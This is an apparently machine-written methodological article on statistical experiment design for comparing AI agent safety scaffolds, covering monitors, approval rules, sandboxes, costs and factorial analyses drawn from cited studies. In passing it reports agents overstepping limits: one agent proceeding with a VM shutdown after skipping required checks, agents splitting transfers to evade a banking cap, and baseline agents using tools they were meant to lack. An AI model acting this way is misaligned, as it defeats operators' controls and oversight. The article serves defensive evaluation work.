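# Experimental design for comparing safety scaffolds around AI agents

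## Safeguards around AI agents and why their combinations multiply

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can do damage before anyone has read its output. Developers therefore surround agents with safeguards, which are protective components such as a monitor that checks actions, a rule that sends some decisions to a person, or a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. An agent's safety scaffold is the full set of safeguards around it and the order in which they act.

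Each safeguard has settings, and whoever runs the agent must choose a value for each one. Only the smallest scaffolds have few enough combinations to try them all on the same tasks and compare how often something goes wrong and how often the agent finishes its work. Experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with planning trials, offers ways to test a small fraction of the combinations and still learn about the rest. Researchers have hardly begun to use it on safeguards. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that most existing studies evaluate each defence in isolation.

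### The agent loop and the three kinds of safeguard

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request, the developer's instructions and a record of what has happened so far. It decides on a next step and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example a shell command to run. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result, perhaps the contents of a file or an error message, to the text that the model reads on the next round. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or hits a limit on steps. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, use the word "harness" for the software layer that runs this loop and supplies the tools, memory, sandboxes and permission limits. The safety scaffold is the protective part of the harness. (Papers on agent benchmarks often call the whole harness a scaffold, which is a wider meaning.)

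A safeguard can intervene at three points in the agent's loop: the text going into the model, the use of tools, and the content that tools return. Chen and colleagues sort defences by these points.

A monitor is a rule or model that inspects an agent's inputs, actions or outputs and flags, changes or blocks them. One monitor might filter a web page for planted instructions before the model reads it, while another compares a proposed command with what the user asked for. Many monitors produce a score and act only when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones.

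Deferral means passing a decision from the agent to a person or another system. When the model decides to make a tool call, the harness holds the call until an answer arrives. Microsoft runs a simple version around its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent can read without approval, but every change waits for human approval, and the system blocks deletions outright.

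A sandbox is an execution environment that limits the files, networks and tools an agent can reach. It enforces these limits without assessing whether an action is wise, so a command to write outside the permitted folder fails whatever the reason for it. In Microsoft's system, the sandbox blocks all outbound network traffic except what the operators have allowed.

These safeguards cover different failures, so developers stack them. For example, Microsoft had told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in its memory, where a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. The sandbox did not block it because it used valid access and crossed no network limit, and the approval policy did not cover the route it took.

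### The settings of two coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines these safeguards in one product. Users can write rules that deny an action, ask the user for approval, or allow the action. The program checks the rules in that order, so a broad denial overrides a narrow permission. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can influence what the agent attempts but not what the program permits.

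Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in "auto mode", which adds a monitor. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through a fixed sequence of checks, starting with the user's rules. Most reads and most edits inside the working folder are then allowed, and nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that reviews the action before it runs. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and continues. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the program starts asking the user again. A monitor that blocks more often will therefore also make the program defer to the user more often, even if nobody changes the deferral setting.

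Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six permission modes, including auto mode. They range from one that runs only reads without a prompt to one that runs nearly everything without a prompt. Users can also choose to run shell commands in a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox lets these commands write only in the working folder and contact only approved domains, and users decide separately whether sandboxed commands still need approval.

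OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates its controls more cleanly, so they are easy to count. OpenAI describes three common sandbox modes: read-only, writing within the workspace, and full access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes an approval policy, under which Codex asks before doing anything outside a known-safe set, asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never asks. The reviewer who answers can be the user or a second agent. Network access can be off, open, or restricted to a list of destinations, and web search can be cached, live, or disabled. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations, although some are equivalent because the choice of reviewer makes no difference when Codex never asks. OpenAI's table of common sandbox and approval combinations has six rows. Codex also offers a finer approval policy with a separate on-off switch for each of five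 categories of prompt, which alone gives 32 possible policies.

Operators already have reason to compare such combinations. In an account of how its staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) said its management tools let it test different configurations by team, user group or environment. The account includes no results from such tests.

### Counting configurations and runs

In an experiment comparing safety scaffolds, a factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings tried. For example, the sandbox mode in Codex is a factor with three levels. A monitor's threshold can take any value on a scale, so the experimenter picks a few values as levels. A configuration is a choice of one level for every factor in a safety scaffold. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task under one configuration. A response is a quantity measured in each run, such as whether an unsafe outcome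 occurred or whether the agent finished the task.

Consider a fairly modest scaffold with six factors:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of monitor | scored list of rules; small classifier; language model that reads the proposed action; language model that reads the whole history | 4 |
| Monitor threshold | low; medium; high | 3 |
| Deferral rule | defer flagged actions; defer irreversible actions; defer every change; defer after repeated blocks | 4 |
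| Reviewer team | on-call engineers; security specialists | 2 |
| Network access | none; approved list; open | 3 |
| File access | read-only; workspace; whole machine | 3 |

The scaffold's six factors have only 19 levels in total, but they give 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 864 configurations if every combination can run. A seventh factor with two levels would double that to 1,728. Order can matter as well. Chen and colleagues count 19,045 ways to stack up to four of 13 defences when different orders count separately.

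A scaffold that works with one model on one task may fail elsewhere, so each configuration needs testing across several models and tasks. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so each model needs to repeat each task. Three attempts is a common choice. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* average three attempts per task, and in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents acting as patient advocates, each model attempts every scenario three times. If an experimenter tests 5 agent models on 100 tasks with three attempts each, one configuration needs 5 × 100 × 3 = 1,500 runs, and all 864 configurations need 1,296,000.

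### What the runs would cost

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a reasonable estimate of the price of a run. Running three frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, cost between $715 and $935 per model, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. The earlier *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar average of $1.84, based on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000 in total.

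Costs vary widely around these figures. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), mean costs ranged from about 11 to 42 cents a run. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents work through a long replay of world events, a single run cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another.

| Source of the price | Cost of one run | Cost of 1,296,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | $0.11–$0.42 | $0.14–$0.55 million |
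| Shi and colleagues | $1.43–$1.87 | $1.9–$2.4 million |
| Kapoor and colleagues | $1.84 | $2.4 million |
| *FutureSim* | $50–$150 | $65–$194 million |

For ordinary coding tasks, the full comparison costs around two million dollars, and the operator would have to pay again after any substantial change to the models or the safeguards. That estimate is too low because it leaves out monitoring and human review. Monitors built on language models make their own calls, and Anthropic notes that on some kinds of account the classifier's calls count towards the user's token usage. Human reviewers cost even more. If one run in ten deferred a single decision to a reviewer who spent one minute on it, the experiment would take 2,160 hours of reviewing, more than a year of full-time work.

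Stopping runs early or using fewer tasks lowers the cost of an experiment, but only so far. Shi and colleagues save 13 to 26 per cent of an agent's steps by stopping a run once its outcome looks predictable. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, puts the saving from using fewer, better-chosen tasks at a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. A 3.5-fold cut would still leave a bill of more than half a million dollars. Both methods aim to preserve scores or rankings for task success, and the tasks or late steps they remove could easily include a rare unsafe outcome, so experimenters studying harm should use them cautiously.

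The 21,730 runs of Kapoor and colleagues, a large study by current standards, would cover only 14 of the 864 configurations. That is exactly enough to test one baseline configuration and then each alternative level of each setting, changing one setting at a time. This plan would show what each change does to the baseline but not what two changes do together, and Claude Code's link between blocks and prompts is a reason to expect that combined effects matter. A better-chosen set of 14 or 40 configurations can show more than this plan would.

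### Where the methods come from

Simulation-based systems engineering designs and improves complex systems by experimenting on computer models of them. Air traffic control is a typical case, since nobody can try out dozens of new procedures on real flights. Engineers in this field faced the problem of too many combinations long before there were AI agents to test. A single simulator run can be slow, and runs with the same inputs can give different results when the model includes chance events. Cano, Perillo and colleagues (2023), in *NOSTROMO*, a European project on air traffic management, describe simulators that are computationally demanding to run and have too many wide-ranging inputs to explore directly. They treat such a simulator as a black box, with no simple formula connecting its settings to its results. An agent inside its safety scaffold can be viewed in much the same way.

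The methods used for simulator experiments need some adjustment for scaffolds, for two reasons. First, many simulator inputs are numbers on a scale, such as traffic volume, but most scaffold settings are choices between distinct options, such as two different monitors, with no halfway point. Second, a human attacker may adapt to a safeguard, while the weather in a flight simulator does not adapt to the procedures being tested.

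Three of the field's tools matter most for safeguards. A screening design is a small set of configurations used to find the few factors that matter among many. A metamodel is a statistical model, fitted to the results of completed runs, that predicts the result of a resource-intensive simulation or evaluation from its settings. Sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a response among the factors, alone and in combination, to show which settings deserve attention. Engineers often use the tools in that order. They screen many factors, fit a metamodel to those that remain, and run the sensitivity analysis on the metamodel, because a hundred thousand of its predictions take very little computation.

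## Choosing what to vary, what to hold fixed and what to measure

To learn what a monitor does, an experimenter has to run some configurations without one. The six-factor example above always includes a monitor and a deferral rule. Suppose the experimenter replaces the scored list of rules with "no monitor", and "defer after repeated blocks" with "never defer". The factors still multiply to 864 combinations, but some of those combinations no longer make sense.

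A threshold has no effect without a monitor, so three monitors with three thresholds each, plus "no monitor", give 10 distinct settings rather than the 12 in the plain product. A reviewer team has no effect if the agent never defers, so deferral rules and teams give 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 settings rather than 8. Two of the 10 × 7 = 70 pairs cannot work, because "defer flagged actions" needs a monitor and so cannot be combined with "no monitor" for either team. The other 68 combine freely with the nine sandbox settings, which gives 68 × 9 = 612 configurations.

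Removing the 252 duplicate configurations, at 1,500 runs each, saves 378,000 runs. Keeping them would also make the average effect of changing the threshold look a quarter smaller than it is, because a quarter of the data on thresholds would come from scaffolds with no monitor, where the threshold has no effect.

### Nested settings and the order of safeguards

Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. *hassediagrams* (2025), following a standard textbook, defines factor A as nested within factor B when each level of A occurs with only one level of B and at least one level of B occurs with several levels of A.

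Thresholds are usually nested within monitors, because a score of 0.8 from a small classifier does not mean the same thing as a score of 0.8 from a language model. The experimenter can make the levels comparable by setting each threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1, 5 or 10 per cent of a shared set of harmless actions. Threshold can then be crossed with the kind of monitor. The reviewer team is only partly crossed with the deferral rule. It can be varied under the three rules that defer but has no role under "never defer", so its effect can only be averaged over configurations that defer.

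The order of safeguards is an unusual factor because its levels are sequences. Chen and colleagues tested two safeguards in both orders. One added markers to text from tools, and the other cleaned that text. In one task, running the cleaning step first reduced model calls from 28 to 22. In another, whether the agent copied a title correctly depended on the order.

With m safeguards there are m! possible orders, which is 24 for four safeguards and 720 for six. Statisticians have studied the same problem for drugs that patients take in sequence and herbicides that farmers mix in a tank. Piepho and Williams (2021), in *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments*, review the main models. One popular model looks only at which member of each pair comes first:

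response = β₀ + Σ β_cd x_cd

Here x_cd is 1 if safeguard c comes before safeguard d and −1 if it comes after, and the sum runs over all pairs. The model has 1 + m(m − 1)/2 parameters, so 7 for four safeguards and 16 for six. With six safeguards, an experimenter can estimate it from far fewer than the 720 possible orders. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (Peng, Mukerjee and Lin, 2018) works out which subsets of orders suit this kind of model. The model assumes that a pair's effect depends only on which safeguard comes first. This assumption fails if a third safeguard rewrites text on its way from c to d, because the pair's effect then depends on whether the third one sits between them.

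A scaffold usually has fewer possible orders than m!, because many safeguards belong at a fixed point in the agent's loop. If two safeguards filter incoming text and two check tool calls, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible orders, not 4! = 24. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) extends the models and designs to such constraints.

### The responses

A comparison of safety scaffolds needs several responses, and each needs a stated set of runs over which to count it.

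| Response | Runs counted | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe-outcome rate | Runs in which the harm could occur | Share in which the harm being tested for occurs |
| Attempted-violation rate | The same runs | Share in which the agent proposes at least one forbidden action, stopped or not |
| Benign completion rate | Runs without an attack | Share in which the agent finishes the legitimate task |
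| Completion under attack | Runs with an attack | Share in which the agent still finishes the legitimate task |
| Escalations | All runs | Decisions passed to a reviewer, and the reviewer's time |
| Delay | All runs | Time to finish, including waits for monitors and reviewers |
| Cost | All runs | Model calls by the agent and the monitors, plus reviewer time |

Any one of these measures misleads on its own. For example, a scaffold that stops all work has no unsafe outcomes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an agent without safeguards finished 80 per cent of benign tasks, and attacks succeeded in 13.3 per cent of attacked runs. A stack of four safeguards cut attack success to zero, so it would rank first on the unsafe-outcome rate alone, but the agent then finished only 2 of 40 benign tasks. A stack of two safeguards let 0.4 per cent of attacks succeed and kept benign completion at 77.5 per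 cent.

It would also score best on delay. Its benign runs took 10.8 seconds on average, against 15.2 seconds for the unprotected agent and 22.6 for the two-safeguard stack, probably because many of them broke down early. Delay is therefore worth reporting separately for completed runs. Safeguards can cause much longer delays. A different pair, which also stopped every attack and completed half of the benign tasks, took more than 15 minutes per run.

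Separate averages for success and safety can also hide how many runs were both successful and safe. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to pick one of three programs for a routine job. All three produced the same output, but one had a forbidden side effect, such as writing outside the target folder. In their first study of 180 trials, every output was correct, but in 27 trials the agent had run the program with the side effect. Scoring only the outputs would have given 100 per cent. Xu and colleagues therefore check the output and the process separately and count the runs that pass both checks, which here gives 85 per cent.

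### Attempted and completed violations

An unsafe outcome requires the agent to try something harmful and every safeguard to let it through. Recording attempts separately from outcomes shows how much a scaffold's good result depends on the last barrier.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get round it. One version blocked forbidden transfers, while the other recorded them and let them through. On prompts that required arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82 per cent of cases in the blocking version and completed violations in 41 per cent of cases in the permissive version.

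Blocking cannot explain this gap, because the 41 per cent comes from the version in which the bank blocked nothing. Yu and colleagues nonetheless interpret the gap roughly as enforcement stopping half of the attempts. Perhaps the agent acted differently in the two versions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to move $2,000 tried one large transfer in the blocking version and made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one. But the paper describes identical observations in both versions and no random sampling, so the agent's first move should have been the same.

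The gap could also come from using different denominators. The study ran 50 scenarios for each kind of prompt in each condition, but gives 100 as the number of cases for this comparison. If 41 runs in each version contained a violation, that would be 82 per cent of 50 and 41 per cent of 100, and the two versions would not differ. We can't tell from the paper which explanation is right. It makes a good case for measuring attempts, but its two figures are a poor estimate of what a block prevents.

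For every action, it helps to log what the agent proposed, what each safeguard decided and what the software executed. Researchers can then measure unsafe attempts and unsafe outcomes in the same runs. Attempts are especially useful when unsafe outcomes are too rare to compare. However, a blocked agent may try again, so counting every attempt can penalise a scaffold for retries caused by its own blocks. Counting the runs with at least one unsafe attempt avoids this problem.

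### Pairing runs on the same tasks

Tasks often differ from one another far more than configurations do. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 of the tasks in every run and 83 in none. If two configurations had received different tasks, chance differences in task difficulty could easily have been larger than the difference between the configurations. A paired comparison avoids this problem by giving every configuration the same tasks and comparing results task by task.

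Pairing also brings out changes that totals hide. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested a computer-use agent on 45 tasks that it could finish either safely or by a harmful shortcut. Without a guardrail, here a model that reviewed each action in advance, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guardrail it again finished 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and 2 stopped early. The unchanged 28 conceals two opposite changes: the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another run that had been safe. It also halted one unsafe run. (Three changed tasks are few enough that ordinary variation between attempts could account for them.)

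Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested a guardrail made of written instructions by running Claude Code on 100 tasks, three times with the instructions and three times without. Each task combined legitimate work with one step meant to provoke bad behaviour. Abnormal behaviour occurred in 69.0 per cent of runs without the instructions and 26.7 per cent of runs with them. Three reviewers then compared the 300 guarded runs with the baseline and coded what the guardrail had done in each.

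| Effect in the guarded run | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Safer, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no safer | 25 |
| Less safe, no legitimate work lost | 6 |
| Less safe, some legitimate work lost | 1 |

This is much more informative than the two rates. Most of the safety gains came without any loss of legitimate work, so the guardrail was not just refusing everything. The coding has two weaknesses. The reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrail, because its instructions appeared in the record. The coding also has no category for legitimate work gained. The table has 55 runs with losses, but the number of runs that completed all their legitimate work fell by only 21, from 147 to 126, which suggests that the guarded agent also finished some work that the baseline did not.

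With three runs in each condition, there is also no natural way to pair each guarded run with an unguarded one. Dai and Wang's count by task is more reliable. Abnormal behaviour appeared only without the guardrail in 41 tasks, only with it in 3, in both conditions in 33, and in neither in 23.

A tighter form of pairing is to record the actions an agent proposed and show the same actions to each monitor. This removes the agent's variability and takes far less compute than new runs. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did this with 324 actions that people had labelled, and their best guardrail classified 79.9 per cent of them correctly. In full runs on harder tasks, the same guardrail reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15, partly because it judged only half of the recorded actions from those tasks correctly. But a replay also leaves out everything that follows a verdict, such as an agent revising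 its plan after a block. Replay is therefore good for discarding weak monitors and setting thresholds, but experimenters still need full runs to measure the unsafe-outcome and completion rates.

### Run order, dates and model versions

Hosted models change, servers slow down and rate limits take effect, so if one scaffold runs on Monday and another on Tuesday, the comparison also includes any such changes between the two days. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) acknowledges this problem in one of its studies, which ran its conditions on consecutive days.

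The remedy is to group runs made under similar conditions and compare configurations within each group, which is called blocking. A block might be one day with one version of the model. Nguyen's blocks are single sessions in which the agents take turns in one queue, so that they share the machine's load and the time of day. Some of the early comparisons were not blocked. In one, an agent solved 20 of 30 tasks, and a modified version solved 17 in a separate session under a different load. Nguyen concludes that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the modification from the effect of the session.

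Experimenters can block by model version only if they know which version they are running. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that a command-line agent declined 32 per cent of cases when it used the provider's default model name, and between 7 and 11 per cent when the experimenters named a specific version. A safety scaffold may contain several models, and those inside the monitors need fixed versions as much as the agent's model does.

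Within a block, the order of runs should be random, so that gradual changes do not favour one configuration. It helps to shuffle the tasks and finish every configuration on one task before starting the next, because the completed tasks still form full pairs if money or time runs out. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) similarly randomised whole agent records instead of individual requests, so that a shortfall would leave complete cells.

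Some factors, such as the team of human reviewers, can't be changed between one run and the next. *Response Surface Designs for Crossed and Nested Multi-Stratum Structures* (2024) deals with experiments that include such hard-to-reset factors. If security specialists work on Monday and on-call engineers on Tuesday, the effect of the team can't be separated from the effect of the day, however many runs each day contains. The teams need to alternate over several days, and for this factor the independent repetitions are days rather than runs.

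Experimenters should record failed model calls in a separate category. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), models managed companies in a simulated supply chain, and the software treated a failed model call as a decision to order nothing and logged it as a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 calls for one model and 8 for another. One cause was a limit of 20 requests a minute on the account. A scaffold with more model-based monitors makes more requests, so it would hit such a limit more often, and the experimenter could mistake the resulting failures for an effect of the safeguards.

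Delay has the same weakness. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, counts the time a model spends generating text but excludes time lost to repeated server errors. A comparison of scaffolds can follow that rule as long as it counts time spent waiting for monitors and reviewers, since the operator also wants to know about that wait.

### Resetting the environment and checking what changed

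Every run should start from the same files, accounts and memory. Dai and Wang started each run in a fresh container with the same copy of the software project, so nothing carried over from earlier runs.

The state at the end of a run matters just as much, because the grader scores that state. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Junjie Chen, 2026) describes a large error that arose there. A benchmark's scoring function loaded the correct solution into the database for comparison and never restored the agent's version. Chen's harness scored each run again after it ended, so it often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that did nothing except say goodbye could pass the database check. After Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, success over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

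The grading error added between 24 and 34 points to each agent's score, and removing it moved the top-ranked agent to third place. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a grading fault affects every scaffold equally.

Testing the grader on cases with known answers catches many such faults. Before using a set of 580 coding tasks, Nguyen checked that each task passed with a correct fix and failed with no fix, and removed the one task that passed with no fix. A safety experiment can test its harm detector in the same way, using one script that deliberately causes the harm and another that does nothing. The detector should flag only the first script.

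The remaining check is that switching one safeguard leaves the others unchanged. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) formally defines a component as isolated if it is the only one that differs between two harnesses and the task, environment, model, starting record and random seed are the same. The other components must have the same settings, but their activity may differ. If a stricter monitor leads to more prompts for the user, as in Claude Code, the extra prompts are an effect of the monitor and belong in the results.

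Settings can change without anyone noticing. In Nguyen's first setup, the name given to the model caused the agent software to label tool results differently in the prompt. The runs still finished, and the problem wasn't visible in the number of solved tasks. Nguyen now compares the requests themselves with a reference. Junjie Chen used a similar check in an experiment where some of the documents an agent reads were translated. A program confirmed that the documents meant to change matched the translation byte for byte and that the others were still the originals.

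Researchers can also check whether the safeguard did anything during the experiment. *MedicalHarness* (2026) found that three agent products offered their "skill" tools in every episode but no episode used one, so switching those tools off could not have measured their value. The same study tested a reminder to submit a missing answer. With the reminder on, one agent's score fell from 0.65 to 0.52, but the whole drop came from episodes that had diverged before any reminder appeared. Logging when each safeguard first acts would reveal both problems.

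The baseline's restrictions need to be enforced too. In *Kepler* (2026), the experimenters tried to measure the value of a set of tools by withholding them from a control group. But they left the tools on the same disk, and all six control agents found and used them. This made the comparison worthless, and *Kepler* withdraws the conclusions drawn from it. If a baseline agent is meant to have no access to part of a scaffold, the sandbox has to enforce that limit, and the experimenter should test it before the first run.

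Holding a condition fixed also limits what the results cover, so conditions that will vary in use should vary in the experiment. In their first study, Xu and colleagues deliberately rotated the position of the program with the side effect, and all 27 harmful choices occurred when it was at the top of the list. A harness that always listed it last would have recorded a rate of zero. In a later test, seven models never ran the harmful program when safe alternatives were available, but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only option.

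## Estimating main effects and interactions with full factorial experiments

Researchers who test safeguards one at a time either add one to an unprotected agent or remove one from the full scaffold, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation. Neither method measures how the safeguards' effects combine.

Some studies only switch all their safety layers on or off together. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested an assistant for business software with three switchable safety layers. One hides actions the user isn't permitted to take, one validates the details of an action before it runs, and one asks the user to confirm. With all three on, the assistant completed 23 of 25 tasks and had no unsafe outcomes. With all three off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong record. These are two of the eight possible on-off combinations, so we can't tell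 from the results how much each layer contributed to the improvement. Sohail and Haider leave removing individual layers to future work.

Removing safeguards one at a time could also mislead. Sohail and Haider name two safeguards that can stop a change to the wrong record: asking the user which record they meant, and asking for confirmation. If either is enough on its own, removing only one changes nothing because the other still catches the error. An ablation would therefore make both look useless, even though removing both would let the errors through. Adding safeguards one at a time fails when two of them work only together. For example, a monitor that flags actions has no effect unless a deferral rule sends the flagged actions to someone.

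*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two kinds of text message for people trying to stop smoking. A month later, 41 per cent of people who received neither kind were abstinent, compared with 43 per cent of those who received either kind alone and 31 per cent of those who received both. Researchers who tested each kind only on its own might have recommended sending both.

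### The two-level factorial and its formulas

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of the factors' chosen levels. With two levels each, k factors give 2^k configurations, so two factors give 4, three give 8 and six give 64. The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates worked out the theory in the 1920s and 1930s for agricultural trials.

The usual convention codes the lower or "off" level of each factor as −1 and the higher or "on" level as +1. With two factors, A and B, there are four average responses. Write them as y₋₋ for both off, y₊₋ for A alone, y₋₊ for B alone, and y₊₊ for both. The effect of A is y₊₋ − y₋₋ when B is off and y₊₊ − y₋₊ when B is on. Yates defined the main effect as the average of these two differences, and the interaction as half of the gap between them:

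main effect of A = ½ [(y₊₊ − y₋₊) + (y₊₋ − y₋₋)]

interaction A×B = ½ [(y₊₊ − y₋₊) − (y₊₋ − y₋₋)]

In the smoking trial, the first kind of message added 2 points on its own but subtracted 12 points when people also received the second kind. Its main effect is therefore ½(−12 + 2) = −5 points, and the interaction is ½(−12 − 2) = −7 points. The main effect plus the interaction is the first message's effect with the second kind (−12), and the main effect minus the interaction is its effect without it (+2).

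The same quantities come out of a regression. NIST's *How do you select and scale the process variables?*, part of the US standards agency's engineering handbook, writes the model for two factors in this form:

y = β₀ + β_A x_A + β_B x_B + β_AB x_A x_B + error

Here x_A and x_B are each −1 or +1, and the last term before the error is their product. Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. A third factor C adds its own term, two more pairwise products, and the triple product x_A x_B x_C, whose effect measures how much the A×B interaction depends on C.

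Any of these effects is easy to calculate by hand. It is the average response where the product of the codes of the factors involved is +1, minus the average where the product is −1. In a balanced experiment of N runs, each average uses N/2 runs, so if one run has variance σ², every main effect and interaction has variance 4σ²/N.

Factorial experiments are efficient because every run contributes to the estimate of every effect, whereas a one-at-a-time plan uses most of its runs for only one comparison. To match the precision of an N-run factorial on k main effects, a one-at-a-time plan needs N/2 runs at the baseline and N/2 more for each factor, or (k + 1)N/2 in total. For three factors, that is twice as many runs as the factorial, and it still can't estimate interactions. Fisher also valued the wider basis that factorial experiments give for conclusions. Each safeguard is tested alongside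 several combinations of the others, so its estimated main effect depends less on one arbitrary baseline.

### Defining the "off" setting

The formulas assume that two configurations differ only in the switches that the experimenter has recorded. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) has four conditions that look like a 2 × 2 factorial: no defences, each of two families of defences alone, and a combined version. But the combined version also includes two extra controls. If it performed better than expected from the two families' separate results, the cause could be an interaction or the extra controls.

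*PACE* (2026) is a better model. It runs all eight on-off combinations of three safeguards on the same cases and keeps the surrounding software the same. Even the version with all three safeguards off uses the full system's code, so the comparison does not pick up differences between two programs. *PACE* also warns about floor effects. If attacks never succeed even without a safeguard, adding it cannot lower their success rate, and an estimated effect of zero is not evidence of how well it would work against harder attacks.

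An experimenter can switch off a safeguard in several ways. For example, if an early filter sends doubtful tool calls to a second monitor, those calls can be allowed, blocked, or sent to a fallback when the monitor is deleted. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that the choice among these options, together with the choice of which internal states count as a block, changed one component's measured contribution 56-fold. Only one of the 19 layered defences it examined came with an explicit statement of what happened to the deleted stage's inputs.

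*Deletion Is Not Substitution* also recommends testing the stage by replacing it with a dummy that always gives the same verdict. If a dummy that approves everything does as well as the real monitor, either the monitor's judgement adds nothing or the test cases never exercise it. In a factorial experiment, the dummy can be a third level of the monitor factor, alongside "on" and "deleted".

### A worked example from a simulated control room

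Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a full factorial experiment with three factors in *NRT-Bench*. A team of up to five agents, all using the same AI model, operates a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sends it misleading messages. The outcome is unsafe if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so no language model has to judge it.

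The first factor, S, is the scenario, in which the plant starts either in a steady state or with a small coolant leak. S is a noise factor, a condition that affects the response but that operators can't control in real life. G is a set of ten optional guardrails, either all off or all on. A is a safety advisor, an extra agent that is either absent or present. When present, it can report but not veto. Two protections stay on throughout: fixed rules that classify each action by how much authority it needs, and a simulated human approver. The experiment therefore measures what the guardrails and the advisor add to these two protections.

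Lee and colleagues ran 72 sessions with GPT-5.4-mini in each of the eight cells. Simulator errors removed two of the 576 sessions, too few to matter here. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Scenario | Guardrails | Advisor | Unsafe sessions of 72 | Unsafe-outcome rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady (−1) | Off (−1) | Absent (−1) | 19 | 26.4% |
| Steady (−1) | Off (−1) | Present (+1) | 13 | 18.1% |
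| Steady (−1) | On (+1) | Absent (−1) | 15 | 20.8% |
| Steady (−1) | On (+1) | Present (+1) | 1 | 1.4% |
| Leak (+1) | Off (−1) | Absent (−1) | 17 | 23.6% |
| Leak (+1) | Off (−1) | Present (+1) | 29 | 40.3% |
| Leak (+1) | On (+1) | Absent (−1) | 21 | 29.2% |
| Leak (+1) | On (+1) | Present (+1) | 21 | 29.2% |

Each effect is the difference in the rate of unsafe sessions between two halves of the experiment, with 288 sessions in each. There were 64 unsafe sessions with the advisor and 72 without it, so the advisor's main effect is (64 − 72)/288 = −2.8 percentage points. For S×A, the product of the codes is +1 in the four cells where the plant was steady without an advisor or leaking with one. Those cells had 84 unsafe sessions and the other four had 52, so the interaction is (84 − 52)/288 = +11.1 points.

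| Effect | Unsafe sessions at +1 | Unsafe sessions at −1 | Effect, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 88 | 48 | +13.9 |
| G | 58 | 78 | −6.9 |
| A | 64 | 72 | −2.8 |
| S×A | 84 | 52 | +11.1 |
| G×A | 58 | 78 | −6.9 |
| S×G | 74 | 62 | +4.2 |
| S×G×A | 66 | 70 | −1.4 |

If all the sessions were independent, each effect would have a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of about 3.4 points. The advisor appears to have almost no effect on average, but the S×A interaction is more than three standard errors from zero. The advisor cut the unsafe-outcome rate from 23.6 to 9.7 per cent in the steady plant and raised it from 26.4 to 34.7 per cent in the leaking plant. Because these changes largely cancel, an operator who looked only at the main effect might remove the advisor to save money and lose a large benefit during normal running.

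The evidence that the advisor is harmful during a leak is weaker than the evidence that its effect differs between the scenarios. The 8.3-point increase during the leak has a standard error of about 5.4, so it could be due to chance, while the 13.9-point decrease in the steady plant is more than three times its standard error.

The guardrails and the advisor also seem to depend on each other. Averaged over the two scenarios, the rates are:

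| | Advisor absent | Advisor present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails off | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| Guardrails on | 25.0% | 15.3% |

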